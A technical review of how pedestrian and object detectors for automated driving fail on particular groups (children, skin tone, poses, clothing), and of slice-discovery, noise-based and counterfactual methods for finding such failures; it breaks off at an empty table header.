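Researchers have mostly compared miss rates by age, sex and skin tone. An early comparison, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), covered 33 detection methods, most of them older than today's neural networks. On average, they missed children 1.3 times as often as adults. The 24 best-performing methods all did worse on children.

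Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, extended the comparison to four general object detectors and four specialised pedestrian detectors, all neural networks. They tested them on images from CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. They labelled people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, including 19,524 adults and 591 children. The skin-tone labels came from BDD100K alone and covered 2,724 people with light skin and 789 with dark skin.

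The preprint reported that the detectors missed 19.67 percentage points more children than adults and 7.52 points more people with dark skin than with light skin. The final version, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, gives these miss rates:

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
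| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

The age gap hardly changed between the preprint and the final version, but the skin-tone gap nearly disappeared. In the final version, the average miss rate was 0.44 points higher for people with light skin. At night, the miss rate was 9.86 points higher for people with dark skin in the preprint, but 3.16 points higher for people with light skin in the final version. Both versions used 3,513 skin-tone labels, so a larger sample can't explain the change.

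Even the final average can mislead, because it combines detectors with opposite skin-tone differences. The four general detectors missed a larger share of people with light skin, and three of the four specialised ones missed a larger share of people with dark skin. Li and colleagues used a p-value threshold of 0.05 for each comparison. Recalculating from the published rates gives three significant skin-tone differences, all with higher miss rates for people with light skin. Only RetinaNet's difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 24 comparisons, which cover sex, age and skin tone for each of the eight detectors.

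The finding about children is much stronger. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults on every dataset, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. This is also a real example of an average hiding a failing group. Children made up only 3% of the sample, so although Cascade R-CNN missed more than a quarter of them, its overall miss rate works out to about 5.7%, barely above the 5.1% for adults.

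The study does not establish how much of the gap comes from size. Li and colleagues found that children tend to have smaller boxes, as do missed pedestrians in general, but they didn't compare children with adults of the same height in the image. They checked whether the imbalance in numbers affected the result by keeping all the children and randomly discarding up to 80% of the adults, and the gap stayed about the same. But discarding adults at random doesn't change their average size or expected miss rate, so this check could not show whether size was responsible. Choosing adults to match the children's box heights would have been more informative.

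The rain results probably include too few children to show whether rain makes detectors fairer. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three of the four specialised detectors no longer had a significant age gap. Yet the average gap was 21.3 percentage points in dry weather and 21.6 in rain. The published percentages are consistent with 433 children in dry weather and only 20 in rain. MGAN's miss rate, for example, was 14.6 points higher for children than for adults in dry weather and 12 points higher in rain. A 12-point gap measured on 20 children could easily be due to chance, so its lack of significance is not evidence that rain made MGAN fairer.

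Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, found that differences in detection between skin tones could depend on which images they included. They tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a collection of 32,000 images that isn't specific to driving. On the full collection, the detector found people with lighter skin more reliably. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, it did better on people with darker skin. They suspect that the mix of people in an image affected how the detector distributed its boxes among them.

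To control the scene, the researchers then used the driving simulator CARLA to fill a virtual town with one type of pedestrian at a time and vary the fog. Sex and skin tone made little difference, although only one pedestrian model represented each skin tone. The detector did worse on children than on adults, but this difference disappeared when the pedestrians were close to the car. This fits the idea that many of the misses happen because pedestrians appear small in the image, at least for simulated children.

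### What studies found for legs, arms and viewing angle

Pose is closer to the clothing question, because it changes a person's outline. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, used a version of EuroCity Persons in which annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as the knees and elbows. A program then classified the poses of 194,909 people from the angles between those points. For instance, it counted legs as "aligned" if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together, as when someone stands at a kerb.

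The researchers tested five specialised pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a recent general detector. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight missed 22.5% of people on average, with these differences between groups:

| Comparison | Average difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Aligned legs rather than open or bent legs | 6.8 points higher |
| Straight elbows rather than a bent elbow | 4.9 points higher |
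| Seen from the side rather than the front | 3.0 points higher |
| Seen from the side rather than the back | 6.3 points higher |

With so many people, even trivial differences are significant. If the overall miss rate were 5%, a gap of 0.2 points between the two leg groups would be enough. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's $h$, a measure of the size of a difference that doesn't grow with the sample:

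$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{m_1}-\arcsin\sqrt{m_2}\right|.$$

The average $h$ for leg position was 0.16. For comparison, the invented gap between 40% and 5% has an $h$ of 0.92.

The detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with a bent elbow, even though straight elbows were three times as common in the test images. The counts don't cover the detectors' training data, but straight arms are unlikely to have been rare there. A team that counted poses and tested only the rare ones would have overlooked this gap.

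The differences also depend on the detector and the threshold. For the larger YOLOv12 model, the leg gap was 12.1 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 15.7 at 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN, it was only 2.1 points at 0.5. Fine-tuning the smaller YOLOv12 model on CityPersons reduced its leg gap at 0.75 from 12.6 points to 6.8, but increased the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5. This increase matters because people crossing in front of a car usually appear from the side.

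To test the effect of size, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people taller than 110 pixels, about half the sample. Every difference kept its direction, and the leg gap changed by only 0.11 points. Their conclusion that size has a negligible effect is reasonable for the legs but somewhat overstated for the side views, where the two differences of 3.0 and 6.3 points changed by 1.2 and 1.4. The check also does not control for other confounders. For example, someone standing with their legs together may be waiting in a crowd, partly hidden by other people.

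Occlusion had a larger effect than any pose. When a joint in the lower body was hidden, the miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Hidden ankles usually come with hidden knees, so these figures do not isolate each joint's contribution. They suggest that detectors rely heavily on legs, which makes it more plausible that detectors could fail when legs look unfamiliar. The 21.1-point increase is not an estimate of the effect of bare legs, because hiding the legs removes their outline, while shorts mainly change their colour and texture.

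### Why miss rates by clothing are scarce

Few researchers have published miss rates by type or colour of clothing, and the studies of age, skin tone and pose described here do not report any. Pathiraja and colleagues suspected that clothes, raincoats and umbrellas affect detection, but they had no data on the same person in different clothes. The CARLA simulator offered only 50 pedestrian models, which they could not easily alter.

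*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) reports results for individual garments. The system correctly detected 71 of 84 clothing samples photographed outdoors, a miss rate of 15.5%. But it uses a special camera to recognise fabric by the wavelengths of light it reflects, without relying on a person's shape, so we can learn little from its misses about an ordinary vehicle detector.

The main obstacle is that few driving datasets label clothing. Even the large manual count by Fernández Llorca and colleagues did not include it. Clothing labels are common in a separate field, pedestrian attribute recognition, which mostly uses surveillance footage. *CLIPping Imbalances* (Vijay, 2025) presents a dataset of 30,000 such images from 12 countries, with labels that include sleeve length and the colours of upper and lower clothing. These datasets usually consist of images already cropped around one person, so they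 can test whether a program recognises a sleeve, but not whether a car's detector would find the person in a whole street scene.

Teams can try to add labels automatically. Gannamaneni (2023) tried this for Cityscapes with a vision-language model in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets*. However, summer clothing seems to be difficult for automatic labeling programs. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) lists short skirts among the attributes with the worst results in all three versions of a surveillance dataset, and short sleeves in two of them.

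Wrong labels make a failing group look safer. In the earlier automatic tagging example, the model tagged 244 people as wearing shorts, but only 45 of them were. If the detector missed 40% of people in shorts and 5% of everyone else, the measured miss rate for the tagged group would be about 11% rather than 40%.

The errors can also distort the gap in other ways. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) notes that details such as sleeve length disappear when pedestrians appear small or are partly hidden, and that shadows make similar colours hard to distinguish. Detectors also tend to miss people in these conditions. If a tagging model defaults to "long trousers" whenever it can't tell, it will put many of the pedestrians who are hardest to detect into the comparison group and raise that group's miss rate. If annotators leave these people out, the comparison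 covers only those who are easy to see.

A team can still measure the effect of clothing without labelling everyone. In the set of 20,000 pedestrians, annotators could label all 1,035 people the detector missed and a random 5,000 of the 18,965 it found. They would expect about 40 people with bare legs in the first group and 16 in the second. The odds ratio would be

$$\frac{40/995}{16/4984} \approx 12.5,$$

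close to the 12.7 for the full set, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 22. This takes less than a third of the labelling. The annotators shouldn't know which people the detector missed, because they might look harder for bare legs among them.

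## Finding failing groups that nobody listed

Engineers only check whether a detector does worse on people in shorts than on everyone else if somebody suspects that shorts matter. To find failures nobody suspected, they can group the detector's similar mistakes and work out what the mistakes in each group have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery.

### What counts as a failing group

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task formally. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on an example. The aim is to find a group $S$ whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$:

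$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \varepsilon.$$

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, these averages are miss rates. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the 100 people with bare legs in the earlier example qualify, because the detector misses 40% of them, compared with 5.2% of people overall.

The set of all 1,035 missed people also qualifies, with a miss rate of 100%, but an engineer learns nothing from it. The group must also be coherent, meaning a person can describe it well enough to decide whether a new pedestrian belongs. This second requirement is much harder to meet. Yu and colleagues search validation data because a deep network usually fits its training data so well that its remaining errors there reveal little.

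### From single mistakes to a described group

First, a pretrained vision network converts the picture of each object into an embedding, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists, so a clustering program can find groups of similar pictures where the detector made many mistakes. A person or a language model then describes what the pictures in a cluster share, such as "people with bare legs". Finally, engineers collect new images that fit the description, including people the detector found, and measure the miss rate again. They can't rely on the cluster's own miss rate, because the program chose the cluster for its errors.

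Two methods from 2022, Domino and Spotlight, established much of this approach. Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It groups images by embedding and error, and generates captions for each group. Spotlight takes its embeddings from the last layers of the network under test, and a person must describe the groups it finds.

The choice of what to embed affects what the search can find. Yu and colleagues searched for failures of YOLOv7, a general detector, on street images from BDD100K. In the group their method found, the average precision for pedestrians was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall, and the sample images from the group were all taken at night. Poor detection at night is a real weakness, but any sensible list of driving conditions would already include night. An embedding of a whole street scene probably reflects lighting and buildings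 far more than one pedestrian's trousers.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by embedding two crops for each object, one of the object itself and one of a region twice its size. It joins the two embeddings so that a cluster can reflect both the object and its immediate surroundings. It then compresses the joined embedding to ten numbers and looks for dense clusters, treating isolated mistakes as noise. Because it embeds the detector's boxes as well as the missed objects, it can also group false positives.

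### Whether the clusters hold together

Yu and colleagues measure coherence without any labels for clothing, weather or other properties. They link each picture to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the embedding space, setting $q_{ij}$ to 1 if picture $j$ is among the neighbours of picture $i$ and to 0 otherwise. The "manifold compactness" of a group is

$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij},$$

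the average number of a picture's nearest neighbours that also belong to the group. If $k$ is 10 and the score is 7, seven of each picture's ten neighbours are in the group on average.

Their program gives each picture a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij},$$

with a cap on the total weight. The pictures with the largest weights form the group. If $\lambda$ is zero, the program simply picks the pictures with the highest loss. If $\lambda$ is very large, it picks a tight cluster whether or not the model does badly on it.

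The method naturally scores well on compactness, because it maximises compactness. A better test is dcbench, a set of 886 problems in which researchers already know which group an image classifier fails on. The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-ranked pictures that belonged to the known failing group:

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
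| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

The first column most closely resembles a seasonal shortcut. Even with the best method, more than half of the top ten pictures came from outside the failing group, so a person looking for what the pictures have in common could easily pick the wrong property.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) give an example of such confusion in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They tested a classifier on the celebrity photographs of CelebA, where the right answer was always "person". It was wrong 5.6% of the time, mostly because it named an object instead. Among the photographs CelebA labels as women wearing hats, the error rate was 69%. Domino's worst cluster contained 11,726 pictures and 64% of all the errors, but it is unclear from captions such as "a photo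 of the vocalist person" which pictures to collect next. Spotlight found a smaller cluster in which the classifier was wrong 92% of the time, but Spotlight doesn't describe its clusters.

### Searching combinations of known attributes

Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid the description problem by starting with named attributes. They crop each pedestrian, use CLIP to tag age, sex, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, and then use a program called SliceLine to search every attribute and every pair of attributes. Nine attributes with two values each give 162 groups. Any group the method finds comes with a description, such as "adult, dark clothing". In the CelebA test, its top seven groups included the six worst according to the true labels. The method can find combinations that nobody listed, but only of attributes already on its list. It could name the failure involving hats, for example,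 only because wearing a hat was one of the listed attributes.

The tags also contain errors, so the measured miss rates need correcting. Let $e_1$ be the miss rate among people with the tag and $e_0$ the rate among those without it. Let $a$ be the share of tagged people who really have the attribute, and $b$ the share of untagged people who really lack it. If the tagger's errors are unrelated to the detector's, the true miss rate for the group is

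$$e_S = \frac{b\,e_1-(1-a)\,e_0}{a+b-1}.$$

In the earlier example of people tagged as wearing shorts, $a$ is about 18%, and the formula corrects the measured miss rate of about 11% to the true 40%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the tag accuracies from 60 checked crops per attribute value. With a sample that small, a team could easily estimate $a$ as 13% or 23%, which would change the corrected rate to 55% or 33%, respectively.

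They applied the method to a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K, leaving out pedestrians who appeared small. The detector failed on about 5.7% of the rest. The corrected failure rate was 22.1% for people who were partly hidden and "not blurry", and 21.0% for people in dark clothing who were "not blurry". All five of the worst groups included "not blurry", which is odd because people should be easier to detect in sharp pictures.

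Bad tagging is the likely explanation. Only 48% of the people tagged "not blurry" were sharp, and 71% of those tagged "blurry" were blurred. With those accuracies, $a+b-1$ is 0.19, so the correction multiplies any gap between the tagged groups by about five, including a gap that arose by chance. For a different model tested on railway images, the published figures imply a corrected error rate of about 110% for one group, which was reported as 100%. The finding about partly hidden people is more believable, because BDD100K's annotators labelled occlusion themselves.

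This tagger would be a poor tool for finding the yellow vest problem. It recognised only 30% of the people in bright clothing in BDD100K and 23% in Cityscapes, so most of these people would end up in the comparison group. The railway images, which show people working near the tracks, had a separate tag for construction workers, but the tagger found only about 55% of them.

### Whether the description is right

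VISLIX uses language models to write its descriptions. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers fixed questions about each mistake, such as what the weather is and whether anything blocks the view. GPT-3.5 asks up to ten follow-up questions, suggests a cause, and then summarises the suggested causes for the whole cluster.

Yan and colleagues, several of whom work at Bosch, gave VISLIX to six engineers and researchers with experience in driver assistance and automated driving. Three of them examined a car detector trained on PASCAL, a collection of ordinary photographs rather than recorded drives. From 395 mistakes, VISLIX had formed 13 groups, including airports, buses, motorcycles, and exhibitions where cars stood with their bonnets open. The experts found the groups useful, partly because they exposed labelling errors. In one group, annotators had labelled trucks as cars, so the detector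 was right not to detect them as cars.

The system's written explanations of the failures were less reliable. Two experts called them superficial, and some were wrong. One explanation said that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the detector had more likely found only part of a dog surrounded by them. The explanations also tended to attribute failures to texture when the real cause was the object's tiny size.

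One expert noticed snow in some of the pictures and searched for "Car in the snow weather". He adjusted the search until it returned five false positives and eight misses. VISLIX reported that the detector had found only 27% of the cars in this group, which implies three out of eleven, compared with 78% of cars overall. But the search covers only the detector's mistakes, and VISLIX then adds correct detections only if they closely resemble those mistakes, so it could leave out snowy pictures in which the detector worked well. The 27% is a good reason to investigate snow, but a fair test would start from every snowy picture.

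The experts also found groups that the program had overlooked. One expert saw a dense patch of mistakes by a person detector, which the program had treated as noise. The expert selected the patch by hand and found pictures of people with horses. Only 32% of the detector's boxes in this group were correct.

### Shorts or low sun

Even an accurate description of a cluster may not identify the cause of the failures. Suppose a search finds a cluster of 40 missed pedestrians, and a language model correctly describes them as "people in shorts". Every picture also has long shadows, because the company recorded its summer footage in the evening. The detector may be failing on bare legs, on low sun, or only when the two occur together.

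More pictures of people in shorts on summer evenings would not help. The engineer needs people who have one property without the other, at similar distances and with a similar share of the body visible. If the detector misses 40% of people when the cause is present and 5% otherwise, the three explanations predict these miss rates:

| Fresh sample | Shorts are the cause | Low sun is the cause | Only the combination fails |
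|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts, low sun | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Shorts, high sun | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Long trousers, low sun | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Long trousers, high sun | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The second and third rows distinguish between the explanations. The team can get footage for the second row by filming the same streets at midday in the same week. It may already have footage for the third, because the winter sun is low even at noon and nearly everyone filmed in winter wears long trousers. If the detector misses only 5% of these people, low sun alone is not the cause.

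With gaps this large, 30 different people in each row would be enough. If the team treats six or more misses out of 30 as a sign of the higher rate, it will misjudge a given row less than 1% of the time. A smaller gap would need more people. The team should also record whether the car was driving towards the sun, since glare in the lens and long shadows on the road are different problems. It could also separate the causes by editing the pictures so that only the clothing changes.

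### Searching video without labels

All of these searches need labels to show where the detector was wrong. Edge Case Research's tool Hologram works without labels. According to the trade website MfgRobots, Hologram runs the same footage through the detector twice, first unchanged and then with slight noise added. Engineers look for objects that the detector reports in the first run and misses in the second.

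Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5. One pedestrian scores 0.93 in the original frame and 0.91 with added noise. Another scores 0.58 and then 0.31, so the detector misses them in the noisy frame. An ordinary test on the original frame would count both as correct detections, even though the second was close to failing. The detections in the original frame replace the labels, but somebody still has to check that the lost box contained a person.

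The best published support for the idea is *Putting image manipulations in context*, a 2018 study in which some barely perceptible changes made detection collapse. The researchers used depth from stereo cameras to make their haze and blur more realistic, since haze hides distant objects more than near ones. In some cases, they could predict a detector's performance under these effects without the depth data, which matters for footage from a single camera. But they measured performance using images in which people were labelled, so the study shows that detectors can be fragile but does not show that searching unlabelled video finds the groups they fail on.

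The claims about unlabelled video come from people with a commercial interest. Koopman, who co-founded Edge Case Research, wrote in the abstract of *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Hologram can find misses that depend on an object's surroundings. He and Michael Wagner, the company's chief executive, were both co-authors of the 2018 study. The announcement in IoT Evolution World described a more ambitious tool that changes the lighting, the weather and the positions of cars and pedestrians. Ansys (2020) offered Hologram as part of its product SCADE Vision and suggested on its website that the product also helps identify why a weakness occurs, but a vanished detection, like an ordinary miss, can't show the cause by itself.

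A long list of fragile detections still has to be sorted into groups. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust* (Pavlitskaya, 2022) reports a different automated search that found several thousand cases of incorrect behaviour, more than anyone would want to interpret one by one. Clustering can help here too. In the earlier example, 100 of the 20,000 pedestrians have bare legs, and the detector found 60 of those 100. If noise removes 20 of those 60 but only 2% of the other correct detections, the list will contain about 398 people, of whom 5% have bare legs, ten times their share of the whole dataset. Many of the others will be distant or partly hidden.

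A team should also compare the results with a list of low-scoring boxes, which takes no extra work to produce. If noise mostly removes boxes that had scored just above the threshold, it adds little to what that list already shows.

A serious weakness of the noise search is that it misses failures that occur in both runs. In the earlier trouser calculation, the winter detector gave an upright person in shorts a probability of 8%. At a threshold of 50%, the detector would miss that person in both runs, so comparing the runs would not reveal the failure.

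### Groups that are too small or absent

Searches with labels can overlook small groups. Gannamaneni and colleagues set SliceLine to ignore any group smaller than 1% of the data, which would exclude the 100 people with bare legs among 20,000. Lowering the minimum might not be enough, because SliceLine also penalises small groups in its ranking. If a group $S$ from a dataset $D$ has error rate $e_S$ and the overall rate is $e_D$, its score is

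$$0.95\,\frac{e_S-e_D}{e_D} - 0.05\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|}.$$

The bare-legged group gains 6.4 points for its high miss rate and loses 9.95 for its size, so it scores about −3.6, below the whole dataset's score of zero. A team that cares about rare but dangerous failures therefore has to change these settings and check more false alarms.

No setting helps if the group is missing from the data. If a winter validation set contains nobody in shorts, there are no misses to cluster and no tags to combine. Unlabelled footage from July is much cheaper to obtain than labelled footage, and the noise search can run on it straight away. Somebody also has to watch a sample of that footage without relying on the detector's boxes, to catch people the detector never reports.

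## Changing clothing or pose while holding the rest fixed

A counterfactual test gives the detector the same scene twice with one property changed. This isolates the property better than comparing two real pedestrians, who stand in different places and differ in more than their clothes, however carefully engineers match them. For example, a woman crosses the road in long trousers in one version and in shorts in the other, with the same position, pose and light. If the detector finds her only when she wears trousers, the shorts caused the miss. Engineers create the pictures, so the test works even if nobody in their recordings wears shorts.

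### Scoring the pairs

Engineers count flips, meaning pairs in which the detector finds the person in one version and misses them in the other. Suppose they make 500 pairs and get these invented results:

| | Shorts: found | Shorts: missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers: found | 430 | 46 | 476 |
| Trousers: missed | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 436 | 64 | 500 |

The detector misses 24 of the 500 people in trousers (4.8%) and 64 of the same people in shorts (12.8%), a difference of 8 percentage points. In 448 pairs it finds both versions or misses both, so these pairs don't contribute to the difference. The other 52 pairs are flips, and in 46 of them it misses only the version in shorts. As with matched pairs, the evidence depends on how unevenly the flips split, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 46 to 6 only about once in 100 million trials.

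With $b$ flips in one direction, $c$ in the other and $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 1.4 points here. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 5 to 11 points. Two separate samples of 500 people with the same miss rates would give a standard error of 1.8.

The six flips in the other direction show that detectors also react to changes that shouldn't matter. Engineers can measure this by swapping navy trousers for black ones. If that swap flips 2% of pairs, a similar rate for shorts is no evidence of a problem with bare legs. They also need many different people in the pairs, because results from 500 pictures of one simulated woman could reflect a quirk of that figure.

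A test that changes only trousers to shorts could miss Koopman's bush example, which also needs a green top. Engineers can cover it by making four versions of each scene, one for each combination of trousers or shorts with a white or green shirt. Suppose the detector misses 5% of people in trousers and a white shirt, 6% in shorts and a white shirt, 6% in trousers and a green shirt, and 30% in shorts and a green shirt. Shorts then add one percentage point to the miss rate when the shirt is white and 24 points when it is green.

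Whether a flip is dangerous depends on how far away the person is. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, studied stop signs at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and asked whether detectors recognise a sign while the car can still stop comfortably. For a speed of $s$ kilometres per hour, a reaction time of $r$ seconds and a friction coefficient $f$, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

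$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}.$$

At 30 miles an hour with a one-second reaction time, this gives 26 metres on dry asphalt ($f=0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f=0.25$). The same calculation works for pedestrians. If a detector first finds a person at 60 metres when they wear trousers but only at 35 metres when they wear shorts, the car can stop comfortably in both cases on a dry road, but on a wet road it can stop in time only if the person is wearing trousers.

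### Three ways to make the pairs

Engineers can render both versions in a simulator, edit a real picture with a generative model, or stage the scene twice on a test track.

| | Simulation | Generative editing | Staged scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to set up, low for each extra pair | Seconds of computing per picture, plus checking | Track, car, staff and time for every run |
| Realism | Skin, cloth and light may look artificial | Real street, invented clothing | Real sensors and clothes, often a dummy |
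| What it can alter | Clothing, pose, light, place and weather | Mainly clothing and its colour | Clothing, lighting and speed, with limited poses |
| Sensors tested | Camera, plus radar and lidar if modelled | Camera | All the car's sensors, and its brakes |

Simulation gives the most control, but only over what the simulator contains. CARLA, for example, has few pedestrian models, and they are hard to alter. The results also have to carry over to real cameras. Vassilev and colleagues warn that simulated data alone are insufficient for training in high-risk environments. They compared their findings with footage from a test vehicle, but only qualitatively, so the comparison supports the general pattern more than any particular number.

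Regulators are starting to accept simulated evidence. According to DVN's *AEB & L2+,L4 Safety Assessment Workshop* (2026), a summary of an industry meeting near Detroit, China's coming rules on automatic emergency braking will allow simulation in up to 67% of use cases if the company shows that the simulation is accurate. Ansys, a simulation vendor, claimed 97% accuracy for its own tools at the same meeting. Even an accurate simulator might render bare skin in a way that makes a person unusually easy or hard for a particular detector to recognize. A team can check by recreating a few of its simulated pairs in the real world and seeing whether the detector's result changes in the same ones.

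Generative editing keeps the real street and replaces only the clothes. *Try Harder* (2025) describes two ways of doing this for person re-identification, which means recognising the same person in different pictures. The first uses a virtual try-on model and takes about 15 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card. The second marks the clothing and has an image generator fill that area with new clothing, leaving the face, body shape and posture unchanged. It is about 15 times faster, so editing 10,000 pedestrians would take less than three hours instead of about 42.

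Both methods have weaknesses that matter for driving footage. The try-on model does much worse on low-quality pictures and awkward viewing angles, which are common when a car films people in the distance. The faster method produces different clothes each time from the same instruction, so someone has to check that the result shows shorts. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* shows how specific the instructions may need to be. To generate pedestrians in short skirts, the researchers had to tell the generator to avoid trousers, long skirts and oversized clothing. They generated new people, so their pictures don't form pairs.

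Neither study tested a vehicle detector, and tests of vehicle detectors on generated clothing seem to be rare. Gannamaneni and colleagues avoided generated images in their 2025 search for weaknesses because these images can introduce their own biases. A detector might miss an edited person because of blurred edges or odd textures rather than bare legs. Replacing long trousers with different long trousers would expose this problem, because those pictures would contain the same traces of editing but no bare legs.

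### Simulated pedestrians and missing poses

In CARLA, each pedestrian is one of a fixed set of characters, with its own body, face and clothes. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, investigated why a network did worse on some characters than others. They trained DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, on 7,394 images of a virtual town and scored how well it outlined 24,424 pedestrians. The score is the area shared by the network's outline and the true one, divided by the total area the two cover.

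Characters 9 and 23 had the lowest average scores. Each could have done badly because of its appearance or because it happened to stand in difficult places. The researchers therefore paired pedestrians of different characters who were similar in distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. They discarded pairs that were too dissimilar and averaged the differences within the rest. The table gives the number of points out of 100 by which each weak character scored below four strong ones:

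| Compared with | Character 9, everyone | Character 9, matched pairs | Character 23, everyone | Character 23, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character 4 | 16.3 | 0.9 | 18.3 | 22.2 |
| Character 8 | 15.6 | 5.1 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| Character 24 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| Character 26 | 18.3 | −2.7 | 20.3 | 24.0 |

Matching removed most of the gap for character 9. Its situations were harder, and the strong characters did badly in them too. Character 4, for example, scored 41 in situations like character 9's and 60 elsewhere. Adding more pictures of character 9 to the training data would probably not help much. For character 23, the gap grew after matching, so something about its appearance is probably the cause. It also appeared only half as often in the training data as character 26, the strongest, so adding more examples of it could help.

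Gannamaneni and colleagues considered it too expensive to render each scene again, so they matched existing pedestrians, which falls short of a true counterfactual test. The two people in a pair can have different backgrounds and lighting, and the characters differ in more than clothing. The researchers also left out pedestrians the network failed to mark at all, and they seem to have scored the network on its own training images. The results therefore measure the quality of the outlines, not how often a detector would miss someone because of their clothes.

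*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) put the same simulated people into unusual poses and left their surroundings unchanged. Across the 968 people, the detection rate of OWLv2, a detector that searches for whatever a written prompt describes, fell by 14.7 percentage points. Some of the drop occurred because crouching people take up less height in the image, but it was still 10.0 points among people matched for that height. The evidence was weaker in a restricted subset of the scenes. A new pose can also change a person's outline and hide parts of the body, so the test changed more than one thing.

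The researchers also found that a filter that checks the quality of pose data was more likely to reject these postures. A company that cleaned its training data with such a filter would remove examples its detector particularly needs.

Engineers can apply the same idea to training data by comparing detectors trained on sets that differ in one property. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), which presents a search-and-rescue dataset recorded with lidar, ordinary cameras and thermal cameras, reports training several detectors twice, once on all the data and once without any people lying down. Without those examples, each detector, whatever its design, lost almost all its accuracy on people lying down, while overall accuracy fell only modestly for most of them.

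This is some of the clearest evidence that a missing attribute can cause a failure, and that the failure can go unnoticed in an overall score. Removing people who were lying down also made the training set smaller, but a general lack of examples would have hurt detection of the other poses too. Lying down changes a person's appearance far more than wearing shorts instead of trousers, so leaving out shorts would probably have a smaller effect. Training one detector with people in shorts and another without them would test Koopman's explanation directly.

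### Familiar objects in unusual orientations

Computers can turn a rendered object to any angle, so researchers have tested orientation more thoroughly than clothing. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic (20 vehicles and 10 street objects, such as a traffic light). To check that the renderings were good enough, they first tested them on Inception-v3, an image classifier. It named the objects correctly in 83% of ordinary rendered views, compared with 77% of real photographs in a standard test.

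When the objects were placed at random angles and positions, the median share of correct answers fell to 3.09%. Turning an object about ten degrees was sometimes enough to make a right answer wrong. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 75.5% also fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of images.

The 3% figure greatly exaggerates road risk. Most random orientations, such as a bus standing on its nose, almost never occur on a road, and some of the objects were far from the camera. The classifier also had to choose from 1,000 labels, so calling an overturned bus a truck counted as an error, although a car should brake for either. The result is better evidence that the classifier had learned objects from particular views and did not recognise their shape from other views.

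Adding the difficult poses to the training data did little to improve recognition of other objects of the same class. According to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), doing this on a larger scale is hard because collecting enough real pictures is impractical, and generating them would take a very large library of good 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

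In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and networks on the same images. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and rotated, producing 147 images. For each image, people and models chose between two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Half of the people first saw their images for 40 milliseconds each, and the other half for 150 milliseconds. Everyone then saw the same images again for as long as they liked.

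| Who answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
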